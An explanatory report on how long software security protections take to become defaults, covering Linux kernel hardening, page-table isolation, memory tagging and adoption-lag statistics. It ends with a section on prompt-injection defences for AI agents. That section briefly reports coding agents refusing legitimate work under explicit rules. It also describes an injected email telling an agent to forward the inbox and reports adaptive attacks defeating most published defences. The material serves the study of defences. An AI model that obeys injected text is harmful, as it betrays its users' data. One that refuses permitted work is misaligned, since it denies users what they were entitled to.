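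The alternative is to confine existing software in a virtual machine, as Boeing did with the camera software. This protects whatever is outside the virtual machine. The approach suits a helicopter because its critical software is fairly small and can run separately. On a laptop, the browser, the email program and the documents would probably all end up in the same Linux virtual machine, where a flaw in Linux would expose them just as it does now. Dividing them among several virtual machines would help, but people expect to move files and text freely between programs, and each channel that allows this weakens the separation.

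Verified cryptography reached ordinary users much sooner. The main paper on HACL*, a library of cryptographic functions with machine-checked proofs, appeared in 2017. That November, Mozilla released Firefox 57 with HACL*'s version of Curve25519, a calculation that lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key. Users received it in an ordinary update, and websites and the rest of the browser did not have to change because the new code took the same inputs and produced the same outputs as the old.

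Cryptographic functions are also easier to specify, since each one computes a formula that is already public. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can concisely state what makes a microkernel correct. They list another verified example, a message-authentication function that has only 407 lines of code and was as fast as the version of the widely used OpenSSL library they compared it with. Proof doesn't always slow adoption. HACL* and seL4 both came with proofs, and the main difference was how much else had to change for people to adopt them.

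Companies have had little legal reason to take on the larger change. Tony Hoare, the computer scientist who set out a logic for proving programs correct in 1969, expected fear of lawsuits over software errors to drive verification. Andronick recounts that Hoare concluded in 2009 that this had not happened because "the defense of 'state-of-the-art' practice would always prevail". A company can defend itself by showing that it worked as carefully as its competitors, and hardly any of them verify their software. Verification would therefore have to become common before the law could push companies towards it. Hoare thought lower costs were a much stronger incentive.

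AI could reduce this work. Because a proof checker verifies every step, a team can use a language model's proof without trusting the model. The best candidates are the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 and the repairs after each change, such as the person-year spent on the new reply mechanism. It is still uncertain how much effort AI will save on a whole kernel, because the kernel's invariants depend on one another and a single change can affect many of them. If proofs took less work, teams could also verify drivers, file systems and the parts of seL4 where Anthropic reported problems. Easier proofs would not have kept the HACMS ground vehicle from hitting obstacles, because its software followed a wrong description of how quickly the vehicle could stop.

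## Who carries a protection into the product, and what a crisis changes

Boeing's engineers moved a helicopter's software onto seL4 in a DARPA programme. Most protections have no such sponsor, so somebody has to persuade the developers of an existing system to adopt them. For Linux kernel protections, this has taken from a few months to thirteen years.

### The work of a champion

A champion usually starts by splitting a protection into smaller changes. Kernel developers submit each change by email as a series of small patches. The maintainers of the affected parts review the patches and ask for corrections, and the developer sends a new version. In a heated mailing-list thread, *It looks like there will be no more public versions of PaX*, Rik van Riel (2017) of Red Hat told a critic that nobody can work around this, because people have to review the code.

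The champion also has to measure the change's overhead, as Kees Cook did when he counted the canaries and bytes that each compiler option added to the kernel. After the merge, someone has to fix what breaks and keep the protection working while other developers change the code around it. PaX's pseudonymous author, who signs as PaX Team (2017), gave an example in the same thread of how this can go wrong. A student had contributed a security-related networking feature through a Google programme, and the kernel developers who later maintained it introduced several exploitable flaws. Slides by Cook (2018) list reviewers, testers and backporters (people who adapt a change to older kernels still in use) as scarce resources alongside developers.

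All this effort goes into the standard kernel because most device makers use little else. Van Riel wrote that many of them won't use a protection unless it is already in the kernel and on by default. Cook (2017) explained that a company with a small kernel team stays close to the standard version so its developers can ask for help. Even the team behind Chrome OS, which Cook considered one of the most paranoid designs on the market, could not agree to use grsecurity.

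### Why PaX and grsecurity stayed outside

PaX began in 2000 as one person's weekend project. Brad Spengler's grsecurity, which combined PaX with further protections, followed soon after. In *When Posturing Meets Reality*, Spengler (2015) estimated demand for it at millions of devices and systems. Van Riel, who had first guessed a few tens of thousands, accepted that millions might be right but noted that this was still a tiny fraction of all Linux systems.

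In January 2009, a user asked for grsecurity to be merged because the project was about to close, and Linus Torvalds explained why he had kept the patches out. In *Grsecurity is about to be discontinued, unless*, Torvalds (2009) wrote that they mixed sensible code with "totally insane and very annoying and invasive code". His example was code that imitated non-executable memory on processors without it, which he expected to remain a burden long after new hardware had made it pointless. He also blamed PaX's developers for refusing to separate out the sensible parts. He said much of PaX had been merged anyway, mostly because other people had separated out those parts.

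Spengler answered that the example described Red Hat's Exec Shield better than PaX. In 2015, Torvalds said he was glad he had refused PaX's protection against running a program's code with kernel privileges. Spengler objected that nobody had ever submitted it. He and PaX's author worked in their free time, and staying outside the official kernel let them improve protections without first convincing anyone. It also let users choose how much speed to give up, as with grsecurity's high-security and performance modes.

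Both sides agree that PaX's developers did not split up their work and submit it. Torvalds saw this as unwillingness, while PaX's author saw the task as thousands of hours of labour that companies wanted for free. Both can be true, and either way the vast majority of Linux users went without the protections.

### The Kernel Self-Protection Project

In *Kernel Hardening* (August 2015), James Morris proposed discussing the subject at that year's Kernel Summit, an invitation-only meeting of developers. Flaws kept turning up that grsecurity stopped but the standard kernel did not. At the summit in October, Cook argued that fixing bugs was not enough. He gave his reasoning in later slides, *Kernel Self Protection Project Update* (2017), citing a 2010 study which found that a security flaw stayed in the kernel for about five years on average before anyone fixed it. Flaws last even longer on phones,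 and by 2017 more than two billion Android devices were in use, most of them with an old kernel.

On 5 November 2015 the Washington Post published an article critical of Linux security. That day Cook (2015) announced the *Kernel Self Protection Project*, listed PaX and grsecurity features, and asked volunteers to pick some. PaX's author maintains that the article alarmed executives and led Google to assign Cook to the work. Since Cook had argued for this work at the summit the week before, the article probably helped an effort that was already under way.

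In *The status of kernel hardening*, Corbet (2016) of the Linux news site LWN describes what the project had achieved after a year. Three cases show how differently the transfers went:

- **Read-only kernel code.** The kernel already had an option that stopped anyone from overwriting its code, but its name marked it as a debugging aid. Developers turned it on by default for PCs in Linux 4.6 (May 2016). PaX had introduced KERNEXEC, a broader protection of the same kind, in 2003.
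- **Checked copying.** When the kernel copies data to or from a program, an attacker may be able to make the copy longer than the object it belongs to. PaX's USERCOPY checked for this. By November 2016 the standard kernel had about a third of its protections.
- **Reference counts.** The kernel counts how many places still use an object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. An attacker who pushes the counter past its maximum can make it wrap round to zero, so the kernel frees memory that is still in use. PaX's REFCOUNT made the counter stick at a high value instead. In November 2016 the kernel developer Peter Zijlstra rejected Cook's first attempt to bring this over, and by the following May the project was working on a separate type of counter.

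Cook argued that this review improved the code and had found bugs in PaX. One reviewer did discover that a version of REFCOUNT could crash the kernel. But PaX's author said a supposed bug in PaX came from a failure to adapt USERCOPY to Linux 4.6. That release had added padding in front of some memory objects, and Cook had taken the code from a version written for 4.5. PaX's author also objected that a maintainer had insisted on checking each data copy against the space allocated to an object instead of the space it used. The kernel could then hand a program the unused bytes at the end, which might contain leftover data. If this account is right, a compromise needed to get the protection accepted made it less effective.

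Cook defended such compromises. PaX's author regarded a new method for catching kernel stack overflows as an inferior and buggy copy of grsecurity's. Cook wrote that nobody else had developed one for the standard kernel and that he would rather have it than not. The copy was worse than what grsecurity users already had, but everyone else had no such protection before it.

The arguments about credit and pay did more lasting damage. After the 2015 summit, a reader of LWN's *Kernel security* (2015) complained that neither Cook nor the article had mentioned where the ideas came from, and Corbet replied that the patches had come up in other sessions. Cook later wrote that grsecurity had refused to submit its work even for money. PaX's author replied that no company had ever made an offer, and gave every company permission to publish any email that proved otherwise. The two may have been talking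 about different people, because Cook counted Emese Revfy as part of grsecurity and PaX's author did not. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation fund, had paid her to port PaX's compiler plugin system.

Funding alone did not solve the problem. Corbet's *Security part 2* (2015) reports that the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said at the 2015 summit that the fund was willing to pay for the work but could not find anyone to do it. A year later, the fund conceded in its annual report that Revfy had stepped back because approval took so long.

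In late April 2017 grsecurity stopped publishing its patches. Users without a contract lost the protections, including those that developers had not yet copied into the standard kernel. Cook had warned that relying on a separate version carried this risk, though the long quarrel over copying had helped cause grsecurity's decision.

### From KAISER to page-table isolation

That spring Daniel Gruss and colleagues at Graz University of Technology were trying to repair address randomization for the kernel. Operating systems had long kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space and relied on the processor to block access to it. A program that tried to access a kernel address got an error, but the time the error took revealed whether the kernel was using that address. In one attack that Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017) tested in *KASLR is Dead*, the error took 12,282 processor cycles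 for an address in use and 12,307 for an empty one. An attacker could find the kernel by trying many addresses.

Their patch, KAISER, gives each program two sets of page tables, which the processor uses to find where an address lies in physical memory. While the program runs, the processor uses a set that leaves out nearly all of the kernel. The processor switches to the full set when the program makes a system call (a request to the kernel) or a device interrupts it, then switches back. With KAISER, the error took 14,621 cycles whether or not the kernel was using the address.

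Gruss sent the patch to kernel developers on 4 May 2017. One developer asked how it differed from a much older patch that had also split the address space. Gruss replied that the approach was similar but needed fewer changes, and that newer processors switched page tables faster (Gruss, 2017, *x86_64*). The patch then stayed outside the kernel for months.

On 31 October Dave Hansen of Intel submitted a reworked version in 23 patches, and Torvalds reviewed it in detail within the hour. The stated purpose was still to protect address randomization, although the patches slowed system calls (Hansen, *KAISER*, 2017). The urgent reason, then secret, was that Hansen had learned of Meltdown, a flaw in most recent Intel processors and some others. These processors briefly keep working with data from a forbidden address before they block access, which leaves traces that an ordinary program could use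 to read the kernel's memory. *A page-table isolation update* (Corbet, 2018) reports that Hansen realised KAISER would stop this too, since a program cannot read what its page tables leave out. Gruss's group had not known of Meltdown when it wrote the KAISER paper. It found the flaw later, after it began to suspect an undisclosed problem, and was one of four groups that reported it to Intel independently.

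Outsiders noticed the hurry. On 20 December, Corbet (2017) wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that developers would normally debate such a fundamental change for years, and that this one looked like a security fix with a deadline. By then the series had grown to 51 patches and was on version 163. Torvalds merged it on 30 December, 240 days after Gruss's first message and 60 days after Hansen's. Corbet noted in *Kernel page-table isolation merged* (2017) that this was unusually late in the preparation of a release. Meltdown became public on 3 January 2018.

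The kernel developers spent those 60 days on problems that a research prototype can leave unsolved. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018), in *Kernel Isolation*, explain that the Graz group had developed KAISER mainly on virtual machines and one model of processor, to show that the approach worked. It did not handle certain interrupts that can arrive at any moment, even halfway through a switch between page tables. It also left each process's kernel stack visible to the program, where Meltdown could have read it. The kernel developers exposed small temporary stacks instead, which hold little of value. They ran tests that crashed the kernel, fixing the cause of each crash before going on to the next test. Nearly all of those tests existed before KAISER.

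Microsoft and Apple had to write their own versions from scratch. Some Windows antivirus programs and drivers assumed that the kernel was always in the address space, which caused problems until later updates.

### Why people accepted the slowdown

Gruss and colleagues had measured an average overhead of 0.28%, but Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, later said the Linux patches caused the largest kernel slowdowns he had ever seen (*KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, 2018). The overhead comes almost entirely from switching page tables, so it depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Gruss and colleagues had tested on a recent processor, mostly with heavy computation, which rarely calls the kernel.

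| Situation | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Graz benchmarks on one desktop PC | 0.28% on average, 0.68% at most |
| Building a kernel in a virtual machine on an older server | about 10% |
| 50,000 system calls per second per processor | 2.6%, or 1.1% with process-context identifiers |
| More than 10 million system calls per second per processor, without the identifiers | over 800% |

The second row comes from a tester who replied to Gruss in *x86_64* (2017). The last two rows are Gregg's measurements. Netflix's databases, its busiest services, ran at the 50,000-call rate, where 2.6% is about half a microsecond of extra time per call. Process-context identifiers are labels that let the processor keep its cache of looked-up addresses when it changes page tables.

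Most users lost much less performance than the 5 to 10% that Szekeres and colleagues gave as the limit for wide adoption. The monitoring company Datadog, in *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga*, found that average processor use across its customers' machines rose by less than one percentage point, and that the effect faded after nine days. Programs that call the kernel constantly lost more, but their owners had no good alternative to the patch, because Intel could not repair older processors with an update, and any program on an unpatched shared server could read other programs' private data.

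Linux turns the protection off automatically on processors without the flaw, and an administrator can disable it when starting the machine. By April 2018, developers were again arguing over when to use it. Some wanted to keep it everywhere for its general benefits, while others wanted to switch it off for individual programs. Hansen pointed out that the programs that most needed the protection were often the ones whose owners most wanted to disable it.

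### The 2017 panel

On 5 July 2017, between Gruss's message and Hansen's, two security conferences held a joint panel in Bonn on exploit mitigations (DIMVA's *Program*, 2017). The chair, Mathias Payer of Purdue University, published an account of it called *Mitigations*. Thomas Dullien of Google argued that control-flow integrity was the only defence proposed by academia that products used. Address randomization and non-executable memory had come from elsewhere. Dullien thought academics often stopped one step of an attack without considering the whole system. Payer thought stack canaries might count as a second exception, since academics had started them and industry had made them practical.

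This claim was nearly right about the past. PaX's author and Solar Designer were not academics, and canaries are the only clear counterexample among the protections described so far. But it was a poor forecast, because Gruss and colleagues presented KAISER at one of the same two conferences that week. Academics' own code, however, seldom reaches products. LWN's article *KAISER* (2017) judged the Graz version unsuitable for the standard kernel until Hansen changed it, GCC's developers took their canary from IBM's ProPolice, and Microsoft and Google wrote their own versions of control-flow integrity.

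Payer summed up the difficulty of getting defences adopted as "offense is technical while defense is political". An attacker only has to show that an attack works, whereas someone proposing a defence has to argue that its benefits are worth the overhead and added complexity.

KAISER fits this description. Its design changed little between May and October, but by October a few people at Intel and among the kernel's developers knew of an attack that nobody could dispute. So does a smaller protection. In 2016 Cook wanted the kernel to imitate, on older processors, a hardware feature that stops the kernel from running code in a program's memory. Torvalds hated those patches "with a passion" and thought they added little. Page-table isolation then provided the same protection as a side effect. Its developers had marked programs' memory as non-executable while the kernel runs, so that a failed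 switch would cause an immediate crash. Cook (2018) pointed this out in *SMEP emulation in PTI*, the day after Meltdown became public.

But the word "political" understates the technical objections. PointGuard failed because encrypted pointers broke existing software, and better advocacy would not have helped. Even in the quarrel over PaX, its author agreed that REFCOUNT had not been written for the standard kernel and needed a different design there.

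### What a crisis can speed up

Meltdown settled whether to isolate the kernel and brought several of the kernel's most experienced developers to the work at once, but they relied on earlier results. The Graz group had already published working code and shown which parts of the kernel had to stay visible. Andy Lutomirski had just added support for process-context identifiers, which more than halved the overhead at Netflix's database rates. PaX had used the same processor feature for a related protection in 2013, and Spengler had complained in 2015 that the standard kernel still did not use it. The developers would probably have merged the patch even without the identifiers, though it would have slowed users' systems more. They would have had to start with the design if there had been no prototype, and two months would hardly have been enough time.

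It also mattered who had to act. Page-table isolation lies almost entirely inside the kernel, so a few teams could write it and ship it in ordinary updates. Control-flow integrity on Android needs many companies to supply protected versions of their libraries, and seL4 needs a new system built around it. An emergency might persuade all those companies to start, but they would still have to do the work.

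Pressure seems to work more slowly when it doesn't come from a specific attack. The Washington Post article drew attention to kernel security in general. A year later the standard kernel had read-only code by default on PCs and support for compiler plugins, but only about a third of USERCOPY and no accepted version of REFCOUNT. By contrast, the Slammer and Blaster worms, which prompted the work on Windows XP Service Pack 2, had given Microsoft specific attacks to stop.

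A definite target can also narrow the resulting protection. Gruss and colleagues invented KAISER to hide the kernel's location. Microsoft designed its version of page-table isolation to stop attacks like Meltdown and, to keep it simple, did not try to hide the kernel's location in general.

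## Measuring how long adoption took

Page-table isolation became a default in Linux 240 days after Gruss posted the first patch, while seL4 took fifteen years to reach NIO's cars. Most protections took somewhere between these two times. Any such figure depends heavily on the choice of start date, product and end point.

### Dates for ten protections

Each lag below is the time from the prototype to the first mass-market product known to have had the protection on by default. Smaller systems such as OpenBSD and GrapheneOS often adopted protections earlier, but they are not counted here.

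| Protection | Prototype | Available | Default | Covered | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-table isolation | May 2017, KAISER | Dec 2017 | Dec 2017, Linux kernel | Dec 2017 | 0.7 |
| Verified cryptography | 2017, HACL* | Nov 2017 | Nov 2017, Firefox 57 | no count | under 1 |
| Address randomization | Aug 2001, PaX | Nov 2003, OpenBSD | June 2005, Linux 2.6.12 | Oct 2016, Ubuntu on 64-bit PCs | 3.8 |
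| Memory tagging | 2019, Arm's specification | Oct 2023, Pixel 8 | Sept 2025, iPhone 17 | not yet | about 6 |
| Stack canaries | Dec 1997, StackGuard | Feb 2002, Visual C++ | Aug 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Oct 2014, Ubuntu | 6.7 |
| Non-executable memory | Apr 1997, Solar Designer's patch | Nov 2002, OpenBSD | Aug 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 | by 2021, Debian | 7.3 |
| Control-flow integrity | 2005, Abadi and colleagues | 2014, LLVM | Nov 2014, Windows | by 2023, Windows | about 9 |
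| Shadow stacks | 2005, Abadi and colleagues | Oct 2019, Android kernel | Oct 2019, Android kernel | not yet | about 14 |
| seL4 | July 2009, the proof | July 2014, open source | Sept 2024, ONVO L60 | no count | 15.2 |
| PointGuard | 2003 | never | never | never | none after 23 |

Nine of the ten have a lag, and the median is the fifth-longest, 6.7 years.

Some of these dates are uncertain. isopenbsdsecu.re records that Android's kernel gained support for shadow stacks in October 2019, but not whether every phone used it. Becker and colleagues found shadow stacks in nearly all the kernel modules of the Pixel 7, a phone from 2022, so shadow stacks could have become the default up to three years later than the table shows. The same site dates Microsoft's Control Flow Guard to 2015 instead of 2014. For non-executable memory, the site's *W^X* mentions an optional version for Sun's Solaris in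 January 1997, three months before Solar Designer's patch.

Adoption in Windows is also hard to date because, as Halbronn (2021) points out in *Exploit mitigations*, companies often add a protection to older versions of a product after introducing it in a new one. Microsoft introduced one kernel protection in Windows 8 and later added it to 64-bit versions as far back as Vista, so a 64-bit Windows 7 machine may or may not have it, depending on its updates.

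The covered dates are the least certain. For canaries, Kees Cook's blog, codeblog (2014), reports that 91.5% of Ubuntu's software archive used hardened build settings in February 2014, and Ubuntu switched to the strong canary option that October. But the strong option guards only about a fifth of the functions in a Linux kernel, so it is debatable whether that counts as covered.

### Changing the start, the product or the end

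Microsoft's compiler had canaries four years before GCC did. *Security Firm Discloses Flaw in .NET Compiler* (Bekker, 2002) dates the release of Visual Studio .NET to 13 February 2002.

Sources disagree about when Microsoft turned the check on by default for other developers. Howard writes in *Protecting Your Code with Visual C++ Defenses* that it has been on by default since Visual C++ 2003. *Security improvements to the Whidbey compiler* announces the same change for the following version, Visual C++ 2005. The second account seems more reliable, because a member of the compiler team wrote it while the change was under way. It also mentions that Microsoft was about to build the next Windows XP service pack with the improved check, and the date in the table is based on that statement.

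| Product | Canaries on by default | Years after StackGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Visual C++ | 2003 or 2005 | about 5 or 8 |
| OpenBSD 3.3 | May 2003 | 5.4 |
| Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Aug 2004 | 6.7 |
| Ubuntu 6.10 | Oct 2006 | 8.8 |
| Arch Linux | Aug 2011 | 13.7 |
| GCC as its own developers release it | never | none after 29 |

Canaries reached Windows users in under seven years, but an unmodified GCC has never enabled them by default for C programs. Adoption times for address randomization vary even more. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, FreeBSD, another free operating system, turned it on for 64-bit PCs only in 2023, about 22 years after PaX.

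The median also depends on which product marks the end of each lag. If the canary lag ends with Ubuntu, the median of the nine lags rises from 6.7 years to 7.3. If every lag ends with the first system to adopt the protection, however small, the median falls to 5.4 years. Three of the dates then come from OpenBSD and one from GrapheneOS.

Moving the start date has a similar effect. IBM's ProPolice, whose design GCC adopted, dates from June 2000, and counting from there gives Ubuntu a lag of just over six years instead of nearly nine. An earlier study of reaction times in security, *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014), has the same problem. Elovici and Rokach counted the years from the first report of each of five kinds of attack to the first scientific paper and the first patent. They conclude that industry took one to six years to respond with a patent, but the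 dates they list give gaps of two to seventeen years. The seventeen-year gap is for phishing, which they date to 1987 in their table and 1996 in their text. Using the later date shortens the gap to eight years. Their figures also aren't comparable with adoption lags, because a patent isn't a product.

The choice of end point changes the measured lag most for control-flow integrity. On Windows, it became a default nine years after the 2005 prototype. Becker and colleagues found some form of it in 97% of Microsoft's own files by 2023, so coverage took at most eighteen years. On Android, Google turned the checks on by default for some components about twelve years after the prototype. In the same count, only 15% of the ordinary programs and libraries on a Pixel 7 had them, so Android's lag to coverage is still growing.

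Microsoft's canaries had a similar gap. According to Howard, the company issued several security bulletins for stack overflows in code compiled with the check on, because the compiler had classified the affected functions as safe and given them no canary. Microsoft then added a stricter setting, which developers had to turn on. Vista's address randomization moved only Windows' own components by default, and other companies had to opt in.

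Only five of the ten protections have a covered date, and two of those dates are upper limits, so a median lag to coverage would mean little.

### Memory tagging and the wait for hardware

Memory tagging needs a processor that stores the tags and compares them at every access, so no update could bring it to existing phones. When a program requests memory, the allocator (the code that hands memory out) gives the new block a different tag from its neighbours and puts the same tag into the pointer. If the program writes past the end of the block, the tags no longer match and the processor stops the write. The allocator also changes the tag whenever it reuses a block, so an outdated pointer to the block's previous contents stops working, a protection that canaries don't provide.

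Apple dates Arm's memory tagging specification to 2019. Google's Pixel 8 was the first phone to offer the feature, in October 2023. Brand (2023), of Google's security research team Project Zero, had been waiting for such a device since late 2017. The Pixel 8 offered memory tagging only as a setting for app developers. Brand used a few commands to force it on for nearly everything and noticed no slowdown or broken apps, though this was one person's phone after a few weeks. The exceptions were a few components that Google had excluded, including Bluetooth and the central system process.

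How long memory tagging took to reach the iPhone 17 depends on which of three plausible start dates is used. It took eight years from 2017, when Brand first heard of it, and six years from the specification. If the prototype has to be a working version that the public could use, the count starts with the Pixel 8 and the lag is two years.

Apple's engineers judged the 2019 design too weak to rely on against attackers. It had a mode that reports a mismatch only after a delay, during which an attack can continue, and the processor didn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022, and gave its own processors extra chip area and tag storage for it. Apple's allocators already separate different types of data in memory, so to keep the overhead down, it uses tags only for the smaller blocks that this separation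 can't protect.

Apple's attack team spent 2020 to 2025 trying to break the design. The team could not rebuild any of the real attacks it tested, even after substituting new bugs for the old ones. This is Apple's assessment of its own product, but its decision to leave tagging on permanently is at least evidence that it considers the overhead acceptable.

Android has had hardware that supports memory tagging since 2023, but tagging is still not on by default. GrapheneOS turned it on across its own system the month the Pixel 8 went on sale. Google has so far used it only for a small part of Android, and only for people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* warns against using the developer setting for tagging in normal use because it might make a phone slower or less stable. Compatibility is an obstacle, since even GrapheneOS leaves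 tagging off for most apps from other developers unless the user turns it on.

The Pixel 11 went on sale in August 2026 without usable MTE, and GrapheneOS's developers, who require it, considered skipping the phone. They first thought that Google had removed the hardware to save money. Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) reports that by 1 September they had found minimal support in the processor, disabled in the firmware. They suspected that Google had cut the parts that made it fast. Keverenge's *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (2026) reports that Google's December update enabled MTE, but stock Android still uses it only in Advanced Protection Mode.

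As of early December 2026, memory tagging is on by default in the iPhone 17 but not in any phone running Google's own Android. Hardware explains the first four years of Android's delay. The three years since then have more to do with how much slowdown and how many broken apps Google will accept. A table that records only when each protection first arrived also leaves out reversals like the one in August.

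### Defaults that stop at the edge of an ecosystem

Debian and Ubuntu share most of their software, but in early 2014 Ubuntu had hardened 91.5% of its archive and Debian only 55.2%. Ubuntu had changed its compiler for everyone, while Debian relied more on individual package maintainers.

The gap is far wider for routers, cameras and storage boxes, and not only for canaries. Yu and colleagues also found that 94% of Debian programs, but only 11.6% of those on embedded devices, were in the position-independent form that full address randomization needs. Protections were even rarer in the devices' kernels. Only 159 of the 2,831 kernels that could have had canaries did, and none of the 2,062 they checked for kernel address randomization had it.

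This is partly because delays add up. Buildroot, a popular tool for assembling small Linux systems, did not fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after GCC's developers had accepted them. Manufacturers then used versions of Buildroot that were five years old on average. A manufacturer with that five-year lag would have shipped its first canaries in about 2018, twenty years after StackGuard. Of the 690 firmware images that Yu and colleagues could trace to Buildroot, 566 came from versions released in 2012 or earlier, which supported none of the protections.

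Among 699 products with several firmware versions, the share of files with canaries rose in 83 and fell in 121. Non-executable stacks, however, spread from almost no programs before 2010 to nearly all of the most recent ones, mainly because manufacturers moved to newer kernels that supported the protection on more processors.

Overhead might explain some of the reluctance. On a small Raspberry Pi computer, all the protections together made standard benchmarks 10.9% slower and programs 17.3% larger. But the researchers chose not to contact the manufacturers, so nobody knows whether overhead affected their decisions. Some companies evidently managed to add protections. AVM, a German router maker, had canaries in 81.5% of its files, while eleven other companies had none.

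None of these devices affects the 6.7-year median, because Windows XP had already fixed the default date for canaries in 2004.

### Counting the protections nobody adopted

A more serious flaw in the median is survivorship bias. Anyone looking for examples of adoption tends to start with protections that computers use today and trace them back to their prototypes. The resulting list rarely includes prototypes that failed, so it makes adoption look more likely and faster than it was. PointGuard is the only failure among the ten.

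Leaving PointGuard out of the median wastes information, since it has gone 23 years without becoming a default. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. The Kaplan–Meier method lets them use such cases without inventing an end date. It estimates S(t), the share still waiting after t years, as

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to t at which something was adopted. Here d is the number adopted at that time and n the number still waiting just before it. A protection that nobody has adopted counts in n for as long as it has existed and then drops out.

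Adding three more failures brings the example from ten cases to thirteen and makes it more realistic. The 1998 variant of StackGuard that made return addresses unwritable is now 28 years old. WIT, a 2008 defence that restricted which objects an instruction could write to, has gone unadopted for 18 years. GCC's check on calls to C++ methods dates from 2014, and Houy and Bartel found no program that used it.

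| Years since prototype | What happened | Waiting just before | Factor | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 | Page-table isolation and verified cryptography adopted | 13 | 11/13 | 85% |
| 3.8 | Address randomization adopted | 11 | 10/11 | 77% |
| 6 | Memory tagging adopted | 10 | 9/10 | 69% |
| 6.7 | Canaries adopted | 9 | 8/9 | 62% |
| 7.3 | Non-executable memory adopted | 8 | 7/8 | 54% |
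| 9 | Control-flow integrity adopted | 7 | 6/7 | 46% |
| 12 | GCC's C++ check drops out, not adopted | 6 | – | 46% |
| 14 | Shadow stacks adopted | 5 | 4/5 | 37% |
| 15.2 | seL4 adopted | 4 | 3/4 | 28% |

The share of prototypes not yet adopted first falls below half at nine years, so including just four failures raises the median adoption time from 6.7 years to 9. After fifteen years, 28% have still not been adopted.

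Even this estimate is somewhat optimistic. The method assumes that a case that drops out has the same prospects as those that remain. That is reasonable for a patient who moves away, but hardly for PointGuard, whose own developers gave up on it. If all four failures stay in the count, the final share still waiting is 4 out of 13, or 31%. GCC's C++ check could also be considered a version of control-flow integrity rather than a separate case. Without it, exactly half of the cases are still waiting between 7.3 and 9 years.

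The result depends far more on how many failures one adds. If one added ten old, abandoned prototypes to the nine successes, more than half would never have become defaults, so there would be no median adoption time. The real number of failures is probably well above ten, since Szekeres and colleagues wrote their review because so few of the many proposed defences had come into use. Nobody has a complete list of prototypes from which to count the failures.

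Even if the nine adopted protections were a random sample of all adopted ones, chance alone would leave the median very uncertain. Each lag would have an even chance of falling below the true median. The range from the second-shortest lag to the second-longest, which runs from under one year to about fourteen, would miss the true median only if at most one or at least eight of the nine lags fell below it. The probability of that is 20/512, or about 4%.

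The sample includes only protections documented well enough to be dated, so it isn't random. The protections also aren't independent. Canaries and non-executable memory share a default date because Microsoft put both into the same service pack, and shadow stacks and control-flow integrity share a prototype.

Ten hand-picked cases can't establish how likely a new prototype is to be adopted, or the typical lag to within a few years. They also can't isolate any one cause, since HACL* and seL4, for example, differ in size, purpose and how much had to change around them. They do show that a protection can become a default within a year when a working prototype already exists and one team can ship it, and that a protection can also take fifteen years and still succeed. A decade without adoption therefore doesn't prove that an idea has failed.

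## Which AI agent defences could become defaults, and what they cost

Most defences against prompt injection date from 2023 or later, so it is too early to compare how long they take to be adopted. Researchers have already measured what many of them stop and what drawbacks they have, but the results depend heavily on the test.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The utility loss is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent no longer completes once the defence is on. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), provided the first tests of most defences described here. It has 97 user tasks in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings, bank payments and Slack messages, and its attacks are fixed texts.

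### Teaching the model which text to follow

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes instruction-hierarchy training as teaching models to put privileged instructions ahead of untrusted text. Instructions from the developer and the user are privileged, and text from other sources, such as an email, is untrusted. If a user asks for a summary of an email that tells the agent to forward the inbox, a well-trained model summarizes that sentence instead of obeying it.

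The ranking works only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. Spotlighting, a 2024 method, puts special markers around everything a tool returns and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. StruQ separates the user's request from outside data in the input and trains the model to respond only to the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow injected text. Meta SecAlign is a version of it built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model.

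On AgentDojo, Spotlighting and Meta SecAlign appear effective, with little loss of usefulness. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against Meta SecAlign, which still completed roughly 80% of the tasks. Written rules alone work less well. Fu and colleagues found that general warnings barely protected coding agents, while explicit rules stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse legitimate work.

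### Why fixed tests are not enough

AgentDojo's attacks stay the same whatever the defence, but a real attacker can study a defence and keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

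The attack success rate rose from about 1% to over 95% against Spotlighting, and from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Filters, which are separate models that screen incoming text, did little better. The best of the four let through 71% of attacks, and the other three let through more than 90%. In a selected set of scenarios, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of more than 500 human testers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

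These rates show that a well-equipped attacker can beat a defence, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker will. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and did not study how little would be enough. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

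Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL, FIDES or Progent, the three main system-level candidates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an adaptive test of another defence that works outside the model. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. The result is encouraging but preliminary, since the test covered one defence and three runs.

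### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, an agent design based on the idea that a model can't be manipulated by text it never reads. A planning model sees the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text, such as emails. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The planning model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, like variables in a program, without seeing their contents.

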